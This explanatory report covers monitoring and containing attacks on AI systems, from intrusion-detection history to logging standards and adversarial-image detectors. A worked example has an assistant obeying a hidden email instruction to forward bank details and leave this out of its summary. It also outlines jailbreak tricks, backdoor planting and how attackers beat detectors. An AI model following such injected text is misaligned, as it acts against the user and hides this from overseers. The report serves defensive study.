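# Real-time detection and containment of attacks on AI systems

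## What intrusion detection does and what an AI system adds

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of attack while they run, so that someone can intervene before the damage spreads. Organizations have done this since the 1980s, and most of their tools look for signs of a break-in, such as a stolen password, a malicious program, or traffic that exploits a software flaw. An AI system can suffer any of these because it runs on ordinary computers. Attackers can also target it without breaking in, through the inputs it is designed to accept. A few altered pixels in a photograph can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and a sentence hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant follow an attacker's instructions.

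Real-time detection and containment of attacks on AI systems means noticing attacks while they are under way, working out what is causing them and limiting the harm. A much larger literature covers the use of machine learning to defend ordinary networks, and it is relevant here mainly for its findings on false alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists knowing when a model is under attack among the field's ongoing challenges. Many organizations that run models have no tool for detecting attacks on them.

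### From sensor to analyst

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a computer for signs of attack and raises an alarm. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a NIST bulletin, describes the usual parts. Sensors monitor and analyze activity. A management server gathers what the sensors send, a database stores it, and a console shows it to an analyst. Many organizations add a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which imports security records from many sources and links events across them, so that the analyst can check an alarm against other evidence.

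For example, a company's public web server might run a program with a known flaw. A network sensor near the firewall at the edge of the company's network inspects the traffic. An attacker sends a request containing the string of bytes that triggers the flaw. The sensor matches the request to a pattern in its list of attacks and sends a record to the management server with the time, the source address, the target and the name of the pattern. An alert then appears on the console. The alert holds only basic facts, so the analyst has to check whether the server was still running the flawed version and whether its own log shows a crash or a strange reply just after the request. Depending on the findings, the analyst blocks the source address or closes the alert.

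Suppose the same request had arrived over an encrypted connection that the network sensor could not read. Detection would then depend on a host sensor, a program on the server that tracks running processes, opened files and changed settings. (Radack calls this program an agent, which means something different in AI.) The web server program normally does little except send out pages, but this time it starts a command shell, which opens the file of user accounts. The event may match no listed pattern, but a statistical model of the machine's usual behavior is enough to flag it as unusual. An analyst who sees the alarm soon enough can disconnect the server from the network and rebuild it from a clean copy.

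Some products can also try to stop the attacks they detect, without waiting for a person to act. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) reserves the name "intrusion prevention system" for these. Such a system may end the network connection or user session that carries the attack, block the account or address behind it, block all access to the target, or change a firewall's settings. Administrators can usually turn these responses off and use the product only for detection. The guide is dated. Scarfone's 2012 draft revision was never finalized, and NIST retired the draft in July 2022, explaining that the comments on it no longer applied to the relevant threat models.

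### Known attacks and unusual behavior

The web server example used signature detection, which raises an alarm when activity matches a known attack pattern. The command shell example used anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when activity differs from a learned profile of normal use. Both go back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), though the paper devotes far more space to anomalies.

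Denning started from a hypothesis: to exploit a system's weaknesses, an attacker has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal use gives the attacker away. In the model, each action on a computer produces an audit record that states who did what to which object, whether an error occurred, how much of the machine's resources the action used, and when. From these records the system builds profiles, which are statistics on measures such as logins per day or failed passwords per hour. One of Denning's tests is simple enough to write out. If a measure has had a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the system raises an alarm at a new value x when

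|x − μ| > dσ

for some chosen d. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, whatever shape the measure's distribution has, at most 1/d² of the values fall outside this band. With d = 4 that is one in sixteen. A firm that takes one measurement a day for each of 1,000 employees could therefore, in the worst case, face some 62 harmless alarms every day. Well-behaved measures would produce far fewer, but nothing in the method ensures that a measure is well behaved.

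The model also allowed fixed limits, such as a cap on failed passwords within a few minutes, and later systems expanded these into collections of rules. Slides from SRI, the research institute where Denning did the work, describe a successor called NIDES that ran rules and statistical analysis side by side. Its rules covered known intrusion methods, known weaknesses and policy, such as an alarm after more than three failed logins. Its statistical component compared each user's recent behavior with a longer history, which it updated daily.

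The same slides describe how a person could defeat the statistical half. Some users are so erratic that an impostor on their account stays inside the normal range. An employee who has always abused their access has a profile in which abuse is normal. A patient attacker can change habits a little at a time, so that the daily updates adjust the profile to match.

Even when an anomaly alarm fires on a real attack, it shows the analyst only that something unusual happened, whereas a signature match shows what went wrong, as Khan, Serpanos and Shrobe (2016) point out in *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software*. The unusual event may be malicious, accidental, or a harmless variation that the profile was too narrow to include. Their monitor avoids this problem by comparing a running program with a written specification of what the program should do. They prove that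 it raises no false alarms and misses no departure from the specification, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Their example is a water tank controller, which uses a fixed formula to compute a pump command from the desired and measured water levels. One can write down what correct behavior means for this controller. It's hard to see how anyone could do so for an assistant whose job is to answer whatever people ask, although one can specify narrower things, such as which addresses it may send mail to.

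By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but the people who ran real networks used almost none of them and relied on signatures instead. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) argues that the main reason is a mismatch between the task and what machine learning is good at. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, then classifies new messages as one or the other. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect, which works only if the examples cover all the normal activity on the network. That coverage is hard to get because, even on a quiet network, traffic volumes and the mix of applications vary widely over hours and days with no attacker present.

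Errors also do more harm in security than in the fields where machine learning had done well. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also described what they called a semantic gap. Operators need to know what an alarm means, and they can't learn that from a score for how unusual the activity is. Khan and colleagues later made a similar point. Researchers also couldn't easily measure how good their detectors were, because they had little realistic public data and because real attackers adapt.

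Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for intrusion detection to pick one narrow kind of attack, understand why it should look different from ordinary activity, and build a detector for it. The advice also applies to AI systems, since the requests people type into a chat assistant are probably at least as varied as network traffic.

### Five assumptions

Conventional intrusion detection, whether by signature or by anomaly, depends on five assumptions that its practitioners seldom list together.

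1. Sensors record the relevant events. Denning's model begins with audit records, and an event that leaves no trace in the telemetry (the records a running system produces about its own activity) can neither match a rule nor shift a statistic.
2. Defenders can tell an attack from normal use. The attack either fits a known pattern or stands out from the profile.
3. Alarms are few enough for people to examine. Real attacks are rare among ordinary events, so even a detector that seldom errs can bury its few true alarms under false ones.
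4. The alarm comes in time. An intruder on one server often needs a while to find anything worth taking, and that interval is the analyst's chance.
5. Defenders can isolate and repair the affected part. They can disconnect a server, cancel a password or install a clean copy of a program.

### One request through an AI assistant

For example, an office email program might have a built-in assistant that runs on a large language model. The assistant is an agent, meaning a system that acts through tools, and it can search, send and forward mail. One morning an employee asks it to summarize the new messages and say which ones need an answer.

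The request first reaches the application, which combines it with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Anyone allowed to use the service can attempt several attacks at this point. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user might ask the model to play a character without rules, or write a forbidden request in a code that the model can read but its safety training never covered. If the assistant accepts images, the user can upload an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed limit signs.

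A user can also send thousands of harmless-looking questions to collect the answers, which is called model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues define this narrowly as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters, but the term also covers copying a model's abilities by querying it and learning from the replies. Developers call it a distillation attack when the replies are used to train a rival language model.

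To write the summary, the application fetches the new messages and adds their text to the model's input, which gives people without an account a way to attack it. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads for a user. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, but a language model takes in the system prompt, the employee's request and a stranger's email as one run of text.

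The model itself may contain a flaw introduced long before the request. A backdoor is behavior planted during training that stays dormant until a particular word, phrase or pattern appears in the input. An attacker can plant one without access to the developer's computers. Publishers of training data sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the data, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. An attacker can also offer a finished model containing a backdoor for others to build on.

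The model then produces its output, which may be a summary for the employee or a tool call, an instruction to the surrounding software to do something. Attacks take effect at this stage, though they seldom begin here. An output can contain a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data in the image's address. If a program loads the image automatically, it sends that data to the attacker. A tool call can send, delete or buy things.

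The hosting infrastructure sits beneath all this and includes the servers, passwords and stored model files. Ordinary break-ins start at this level, and conventional tools can watch for them much as they would on any other system.

| Where the attack enters | Attack | What network and host sensors typically record |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Jailbreak | Ordinary requests from a valid account |
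| User input | Adversarial example | An ordinary file upload |
| User input, over many requests | Model extraction | Heavy but valid use, possibly across many accounts |
| Retrieved documents | Indirect prompt injection | An email, file or web page arriving as usual |
| Training, before deployment | Backdoor | Nothing unusual when the trigger appears |
| Hosting infrastructure | Ordinary break-in | Exploit traffic, odd logins, new processes |

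### An instruction hidden in an email

Suppose an attacker sent one of the morning's messages. Most of it is a dull note about a delivery. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, the attacker instructs any assistant that processes the message to find the latest email about the company's bank details, forward it to an outside address, and leave this out of the summary. Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which a model inside an email program forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls. They also list several ways to hide the instruction, including encoding the text and using a first message that only sends the model to a second source.

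The conventional sensors record a well-formed message arriving through the mail server, with no attachment and no malicious link. The employee logs in from their own laptop, with their own password, at the usual hour. The assistant's process starts as it does every morning and opens the mailbox with permissions the employee granted. It sends a block of text to the model over an encrypted connection and gets a block of text back. Then the mail server forwards one message from the employee's account to an outside address, something employees do all the time.

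When an AI assistant forwards a message because of instructions in a stranger's text, rather than a request from the employee it works for, every packet is valid, every login is genuine and every process belongs on the machine. To detect this attack, a defender needs a record of what the model read, what it then did, and how the two are connected. Network and host sensors don't collect this. A log of the assistant's prompts and tool calls would supply a good part of it, but somebody would still have to decide whether the employee wanted the message forwarded, and the employee may well have asked for something similar the day before.

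Conventional tools still help here. A company can forbid automatic forwarding to unknown addresses, and an attacker who tried to do more would be easier to catch. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an injected message with instructions for the assistant to send copies of it to everyone in the user's contact list. Denning's 1987 statistical methods would have picked up the sudden burst of near-identical mail from one account. They would not have picked up a single forwarded message, which may be all the attacker needs.

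### Detection, diagnosis and containment

The employee's company would have three jobs, which people often group together as "detection". Detection itself is raising an alarm that something is wrong. Diagnosis is working out whether an abnormal result comes from an attack, a fault or a change in the data, and which attack it is if there is one. Containment is limiting an attack's damage while it is under way. Containment can come before diagnosis. In the system that Khan and colleagues built, the monitor raises an alarm and the system suspends the program at once. The system then reasons about which component misbehaved and whether a known plan of attack would explain it.

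Diagnosis is harder for a learned model than for a water tank, because the model can go wrong with nobody attacking it. If an image classifier on a production line starts to reject good parts, someone may be feeding it altered images, but the camera lens may also be dirty, or a new supplier's parts may be a slightly different color. Retraining the classifier on recent images is the right response to the new parts, but if the images came from an attacker, it would train the classifier to behave as the attacker wants.

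Containment also changes, mainly at the repair stage. The company can end the assistant's session, take away its permission to send mail and delete the offending message, which are similar to the responses that Scarfone and Mell list. After an ordinary break-in, administrators also replace the damaged software with a clean copy. A prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, so there is no damage to repair, and the model may follow the same instruction again. If the model has a backdoor, restoring the stored copy doesn't help because that copy contains the backdoor too. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that survived both later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

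How a monitor affects a system depends largely on where it is placed. An inline monitor is a check that must pass before an input, output or action goes ahead. In the email case, it could hold the forwarding until the employee confirms it. However, it delays every request, and each false alarm interrupts someone's legitimate work.

Other monitors review the records afterwards. Because they don't have to work in real time, they can compare thousands of sessions. This is often the only way to notice model extraction, since each question may look harmless on its own. Such a review comes too late to stop the forwarded email, but it can show which message got out and who received it, and perhaps prompt the company to call the bank quickly.

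## Interviews with 28 organizations that could not see attacks on their models

An attack can be reviewed afterwards only if someone recorded what the model received and did. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organizations how they protected their machine learning systems, and found that security engineers mostly had no way to detect or respond to an attack on one. The study predates ChatGPT and today's AI assistants, so it describes past practice, but its list of missing tools is still a useful checklist for reviewing what vendors and standards bodies have built since.

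At each organization the researchers, all from Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees. Twenty-two worked in fields that the researchers considered security-sensitive, such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity, and the other six ranged from publishing to food processing. Sixteen built their models with toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten used ready-made cloud services, and two built everything from scratch.

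The sample included no startups, and most of the organizations were in the United States or Europe. It also heavily overrepresented security-sensitive fields, which probably makes the results look better than they would across industry as a whole, since a bank has more reason than a publisher to monitor its systems.

### What they feared and what they lacked

Kumar and colleagues report in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In their findings they report 22 of 25, because three government organizations gave no satisfactory answer. Counting those three as lacking tools would give the first figure, though the researchers don't explain the difference. Both figures come to almost nine in ten. A bigger limitation is that the question covered securing a model in general, including work done before release. The researchers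 gave no count for detection alone.

The interviewers also asked each organization to pick the one attack that would hurt it most. Ten picked poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, and six picked model stealing. Four picked backdoors, and four picked model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Three picked membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and two picked adversarial examples. (These add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations.) No organization picked an attack through the supply chain or through a flaw in the software a model depends on.

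Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users sent it abusive messages, and within a day it was posting abuse too. One financial company worried that someone could do the same to the system that recommended products to its customers.

All 28 organizations said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" and worried mainly about phishing and malware. Many analysts assumed that toolkits from companies like Google and Facebook had already been tested against attacks on machine learning. Organizations that rented a model tended to expect the provider to secure it.

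### Logs and shareable rules

An ordinary operating system logs each new process and forwards the record to the SIEM, which would therefore have a record of the command shell in the earlier web server example. Kumar and colleagues called machine learning systems "illegible" to security analysts because analysts received no comparable records from them. They proposed that developers decide which activities in a system could do the most damage, then attack the system in the ways the organization fears most. Each attack should produce events in the SIEM that an analyst can trace back to it. These attacks directly test the assumption that sensors record the relevant events.

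Analysts in ordinary security also share what they learn, and the most popular format for this is Sigma. A Sigma rule is a short text file that names a type of log and the values to search for in it. For example, a rule can search process records for a web server that started a command shell. Software translates the rule into the search language of each organization's SIEM, so one analyst's discovery can protect thousands of companies by the next day.

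Sigma works because computers of the same kind record the same events in much the same way everywhere. Machine learning systems had no agreed fields in 2020, so a rule that one company wrote for its fraud model would have found no matching fields at another. Attacks on these systems were also harder to write rules for. A rule can check whether a process started a shell, but an altered image has no fixed string of bytes to search for, and researchers had already shown that the detectors for such images were brittle.

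### After the alarm

Kumar and colleagues found four more gaps that affect people responding to an attack under way. One is in how to identify and score a model's weaknesses. When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, it gets a number in a public database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score out of 10. For example, a flaw in Internet Explorer that let attackers run their own code became CVE-2020-0674, with a score of 7.5. An analyst who reads about an attack mostly wants to know whether it affects their own organization, and with a CVE number they can scan for the flawed version. Nobody could scan a model for known weaknesses in this way, and it wasn't clear how to score them. Deciding what a number should refer to is also hard, because an input that fools one model often fools others trained by different people.

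Incident responders first find out how far the damage extends, which they call the blast radius, and then contain it. With ransomware, they look for machines connected to the infected one and take them off the network. A model is harder to cut off because other software often depends on its output. If a bank switches off its fraud model, for example, someone has to decide what happens to the payments it was checking. Kumar and colleagues suggested isolating models from one another, much as antivirus software quarantines a file, but they offered this as a research question.

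Forensic investigators examine a contained machine to find the root cause of an attack. For a model, nobody had settled what to examine. The candidates included the model file, the queries it had answered, the training data and the hardware. Some of these may also be unavailable, since a company that rents a model through a cloud service may never have had the file.

Developers usually fix ordinary software with a patch. Microsoft dealt with its chatbot Tay by taking it offline, which isn't practical for a model running inside thousands of devices. Retraining is the closest equivalent to a patch, but the developer then has to show that the new model works as well as the old one and doesn't share its weakness. Retraining is far from guaranteed to remove the weakness, because the same input can fool separately trained models. Official response guides and a European law have since addressed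 parts of incident response and forensics.

### A catalog of attacks and a place to report them

Kumar and colleagues also wanted a searchable catalog of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, the American nonprofit MITRE's catalog of ordinary attack techniques. This request has progressed furthest. MITRE now runs a sister catalog, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. By November 2025 it held 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI.

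*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems. Many of them target language models and agents. MITRE now updates the catalog monthly, and users can filter techniques by maturity to separate established threats from emerging ones. The project also produced scripts for staging attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. A security team could use these scripts for the exercise that Kumar and colleagues proposed, attacking its own system and checking what appears in the logs. As of May 2026, MITRE was still planning to release the code publicly.

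A SIEM can't run a catalog entry, though, because the entry is only a description. An analyst who reads the entry on prompt injection still has to work out which of the company's records would show such an attack.

MITRE also set up a channel for reporting incidents, the new AI Incident Sharing initiative. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense compared the initiative to MITRE's role in running CVE (CTID, 2024). An organization that submits an incident gets access to anonymized reports from other members (IT Brew, 2024), so companies have some reason to admit to a failure. Cunningham and Dotter don't say how many incidents members have shared. Because the reports go only to members, outsiders can't use them to judge how common attacks are.

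AI products also get CVE numbers. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract company data by sending an email. The CVE system suits cases like this, where one vendor runs the product and can fix it for every customer at once. It works much less well for a jailbreak that affects a dozen companies' models, because no single product or version contains the flaw.

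### Recording what a model did

The gap in logging has narrowed mainly through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry so that records from different programs can go into one system. Its conventions for generative AI cover each model call and tool use, and give every piece of information an agreed field name, which a shareable detection rule would need.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also gives each field a requirement level, and software should leave out opt-in fields unless someone turns them on. In the earlier example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the company's bank details, the main fields would hold the following.

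| Information | Requirement level | Contents during the email attack |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Required (model name if available) | Nothing unusual |
| Length of input and output | Recommended | A total that includes the hidden text |
| Name of the tool | Recommended | The forwarding tool |
| Messages sent to the model | Opt-in | The stranger's email and its hidden instruction |
| Arguments of the tool call | Opt-in | The message to forward and the outside address |
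| Result of the tool call | Opt-in | Confirmation that the message went out |

With the default settings, an analyst would learn that the assistant had forwarded something and could find the address in the mail server's log. Neither record would link the forwarding to the stranger's email.

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for the default. Prompts and outputs are large, so they cost money to store, and they often contain private information, so copying them into a monitoring system creates another place to steal it from. For production systems where this is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry. The document still listed a common format for those references as a task to do.

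The conventions aren't finished either. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and all of them still had the status "Development", according to the consultancy Rubinlake's page *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*. The new repository had no official release by August 21, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. In October the security practitioner Fngi (2026) warned in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* that when a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without any error message. A detection rule would fail in the same way, and the security team might take the lack of alarms to mean that there were no attacks.

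Differences in naming are easy to find. Cloudflare sells a gateway that sits between a company's applications and the models they use and can export prompts and outputs to a monitoring system. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* documentation describes the exported fields as following the AI conventions, but the gateway puts the prompt in `gen_ai.prompt_json`, while the OpenTelemetry document calls the corresponding field `gen_ai.input.messages`. A rule that searches only one of these fields would miss suspicious text stored in the other.

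Somebody also has to add the recording to each framework that developers use to build AI applications. That means finding the right places in the code, matching its operations to the conventions, testing the result and keeping it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), published in November, describes a test of whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with people reviewing the plan and the code. Coverage is patchy for now. A talk listed in the program of Observability Summit North America (2026) in May called real-world adoption of the conventions "uneven".

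### Products on the market

Security companies now sell "AI detection and response" products, which monitor prompts, outputs and tool calls and raise alarms. Large technology companies have also started to connect their AI safeguards to the security tools their customers already use. A common safeguard is a guardrail, a filter on a model's inputs or outputs. Findings from GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, can include whether a guardrail intervened and which of its filters matched, according to AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails*. An NVIDIA guardrail library can write its records with OpenTelemetry's field names.

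According to the documentation for Microsoft's own OpenTelemetry package, each guardrail check produces a record of the decision, the type of risk, its severity and a score. The record should be nested under the model or tool call the guardrail was protecting, so an analyst can go straight from an alarm to the step that caused it. This is close to what Kumar and colleagues asked for in 2020. But the package records the text the guardrail examined only if someone has turned that option on. It also stores each finding under a name specific to Microsoft, so a rule that uses that name won't work on another vendor's records.

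Shareable rules have therefore progressed the least of anything on the 2020 list. A library like Sigma's for attacks on models would need stable field names and recorded content, but the conventions don't yet provide stable names or turn on content recording by default.

In TechTarget's *What CISOs should know about AI runtime security*, John Burke, an analyst at Nemertes Research, names a lack of AI-specific tools as one of the three biggest challenges for heads of security. Conventional code scanners don't catch a corrupted prompt file, and a traditional web application firewall can't recognize a malicious prompt. Burke also advises companies to add several new layers of security tools by buying or upgrading, so suitable products seem to exist, but many companies seem to still depend on older ones. Product documentation can't show how many customers have switched on the new features or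 how well the alarms work. Tests of prompt-injection detectors on realistic traffic give a better idea of how well the alarms work.

### Whether there was much to detect

The analyst who put phishing first was being reasonable, because hardly anyone had seen a model attacked in practice. Kumar and colleagues named four large companies that had faced such attacks, but three of the four works they cited describe experiments by researchers, and the fourth is about Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

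*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) provides better numbers, from anonymous questionnaires completed by 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI system, but most of their descriptions were unclear or concerned something else. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were blank or too vague to classify.

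The remaining five people, 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on the model itself. One wrote about users spamming a system to improve their job search. Two reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A fourth wrote vaguely about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The fifth gave the most detailed answer, describing a partner company's employees who feared losing their jobs to automation and stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data. About half the sample rated the chance of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low.

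Two years later, the same shortage affected *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It compiled 23 case studies, some real and some proofs of concept, and acknowledged that the lack of real cases limited its conclusions.

Most of the people who supplied this evidence had no means of seeing an attack. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, for example, the people who reported vehicle errors couldn't tell whether the errors were attacks. The DSIT researchers also interviewed five companies in insurance, banking and media. They classed some as unaware of the AI in their operations and its risks, and the rest as aware of the risks but without anyone able to assess them. Companies in the first group are unlikely to report an attack on their AI, even if one occurs.

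If nobody reports an attack that didn't happen, the true share of people whose systems were attacked is roughly the reported share divided by the chance of noticing. With 3.6% reporting an attack, the true share would be about 7% if the chance of noticing were one in two, and 72% if it were one in twenty. The survey can't show which is right, so attacks may be rare. Grosse and colleagues concluded that they were less common than ordinary security incidents, though they added that monitoring for them might be worthwhile.

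A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), doesn't help much. It covered 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. Five of them had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, but attackers may never have exploited those vulnerabilities. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. The survey found no such link for a background in machine learning, though with 12 people it could easily have missed one. It also covered 15 students, nine of whom had learned about attacks on websites through security competitions, while no more than two had learned about any of the listed machine learning topics that way.

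An organization can estimate how much it is missing by attacking its own model in 20 different ways and counting how many of the attacks an analyst finds in the logs without help. If the analyst finds two, a year with no detected attacks is weak evidence that nobody attacked.

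## Detectors for manipulated images and why they were beaten

An organization that records every input still has to recognize the malicious ones. For an image classifier, that means telling adversarial examples from the ordinary photographs people upload. Researchers have worked on this since about 2016, so it is a good test of the assumption that defenders can tell an attack from normal use. They proposed many detectors with impressive scores, but most of the well-known ones failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. The results that established this date from 2017 to 2023, and researchers were still dealing with the same problem in 2026.

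### Squeezing an image and comparing the answers

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed one of the simplest detectors, based on the observation that a digital photograph contains far more detail than a classifier needs. Each pixel usually has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, but a person can hardly tell the difference when there are only 16. An attacker can use the surplus detail to make changes that nobody notices. Removing that detail often undoes the changes and leaves the object recognizable.

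The detector works in five steps.

1. The classifier processes the image and produces a probability for each class.
2. Software makes simplified copies of the image. One copy has fewer color levels. In another, the software replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors, which removes isolated specks. A third averages patches that look alike.
3. The classifier processes each copy.
4. For each copy, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If g(x) is the list of probabilities for the original and g(x′) the list for a copy, the distance is Σ|gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)|. It is 0 when the lists are identical and 2 when the classifier is certain of a different class each time.
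5. If the largest distance passes a threshold, the detector flags the image.

The following numbers are invented. A classifier distinguishes three types of traffic sign. It receives two stop sign photographs, one altered by an attacker and the other unaltered.

| Image | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photograph | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | |
| Altered, fewer colors | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
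| Altered, smoothed | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| Clean photograph | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | |
| Clean, fewer colors | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Clean, smoothed | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 1.2, the detector flags the altered photograph, whose largest distance is 1.60, and passes the clean one at 0.20.

Xu and colleagues set the real threshold using only legitimate images, picking a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. The detector therefore needs no examples of attacks, which helps because nobody knows what the next attack will look like. They tested it on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny color photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). It caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It also wrongly flagged 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%,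 respectively, of the legitimate images held back for testing.

The averages include some bad results. The detector caught one of the oldest and crudest attacks only 21% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 43% of the time on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspected that this attack makes larger changes than newer ones do, and that their simplified copies are best at removing small changes.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. The detector measures how much the classifier's answers differ between a photograph and its copies, so it misses an attack that produces the same wrong answer for all of them. In the invented example, an attacker who knows about the detector needs a photograph whose copies the classifier also labels as a speed limit sign. If the smoothed copy scored 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, its distance from the original would be 0.20, the same as for the clean photograph.

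Xu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, but only on handwritten digits. It succeeded on 68% of images when there was no limit on how much it could change them, and on 1% when they capped the change to each pixel at a level other researchers considered reasonable. They concluded that their method made an attacker's job much harder, but left open how well it would hold up. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

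### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers in a consistent way. Some were extra neural networks trained to recognize adversarial examples. Others ran statistical tests on the pixels or on the classifier's internal values, and a few blurred the image or added randomness to the classifier to see whether its answer changed.

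Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows how the defender built the detector but doesn't have it, so must train a similar one to practice on.

Even against the attacker who didn't know about them, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, mainly because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. For example, one detector read the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%.

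The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. Five gave no protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. One of the digit detectors had caught 98.5% of adversarial examples from the unaware attacker, but the informed attacker beat it every time with changes about 10% larger than an undefended classifier required. Keeping the detector secret hardly helped, since an attacker who practiced on a copy they had built still succeeded 98% of the time.

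Carlini and Wagner also examined why some detectors had seemed to work. One relied on a statistical difference between normal and altered MNIST digits, which came from the edges of the images. MNIST digits are centered in a frame whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks changed those pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. Another detector scored how typical an image was of its class, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

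That last result is a problem for anomaly detection in general, which depends on Denning's hypothesis that attacks look abnormal. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody knew of any intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. An attacker can apparently make the classifier give the wrong answer without making the image unusual in any way that those ten detectors measured.

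### Why the test needs an adaptive attack

To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for an image that is close to the original but gets the wrong label. A detector is another calculation on the same image, so an attacker who can run it, or something like it, can also search for an image that doesn't trigger it. Testing a detector against fixed attacks measures only how well it recognizes images that nobody designed to evade it. It is more useful to measure how much longer the search takes, or how much more visibly the image has to change, when the attacker must also evade the detector.

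A detector that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. One of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with parts of it randomly switched off, and flagged images whose answers varied. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. Its designers could have published that figure as evidence of robustness if they had run the same test. Carlini and Wagner worked out why their search was getting stuck, revised it, and fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger, though still invisible, so they considered this the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

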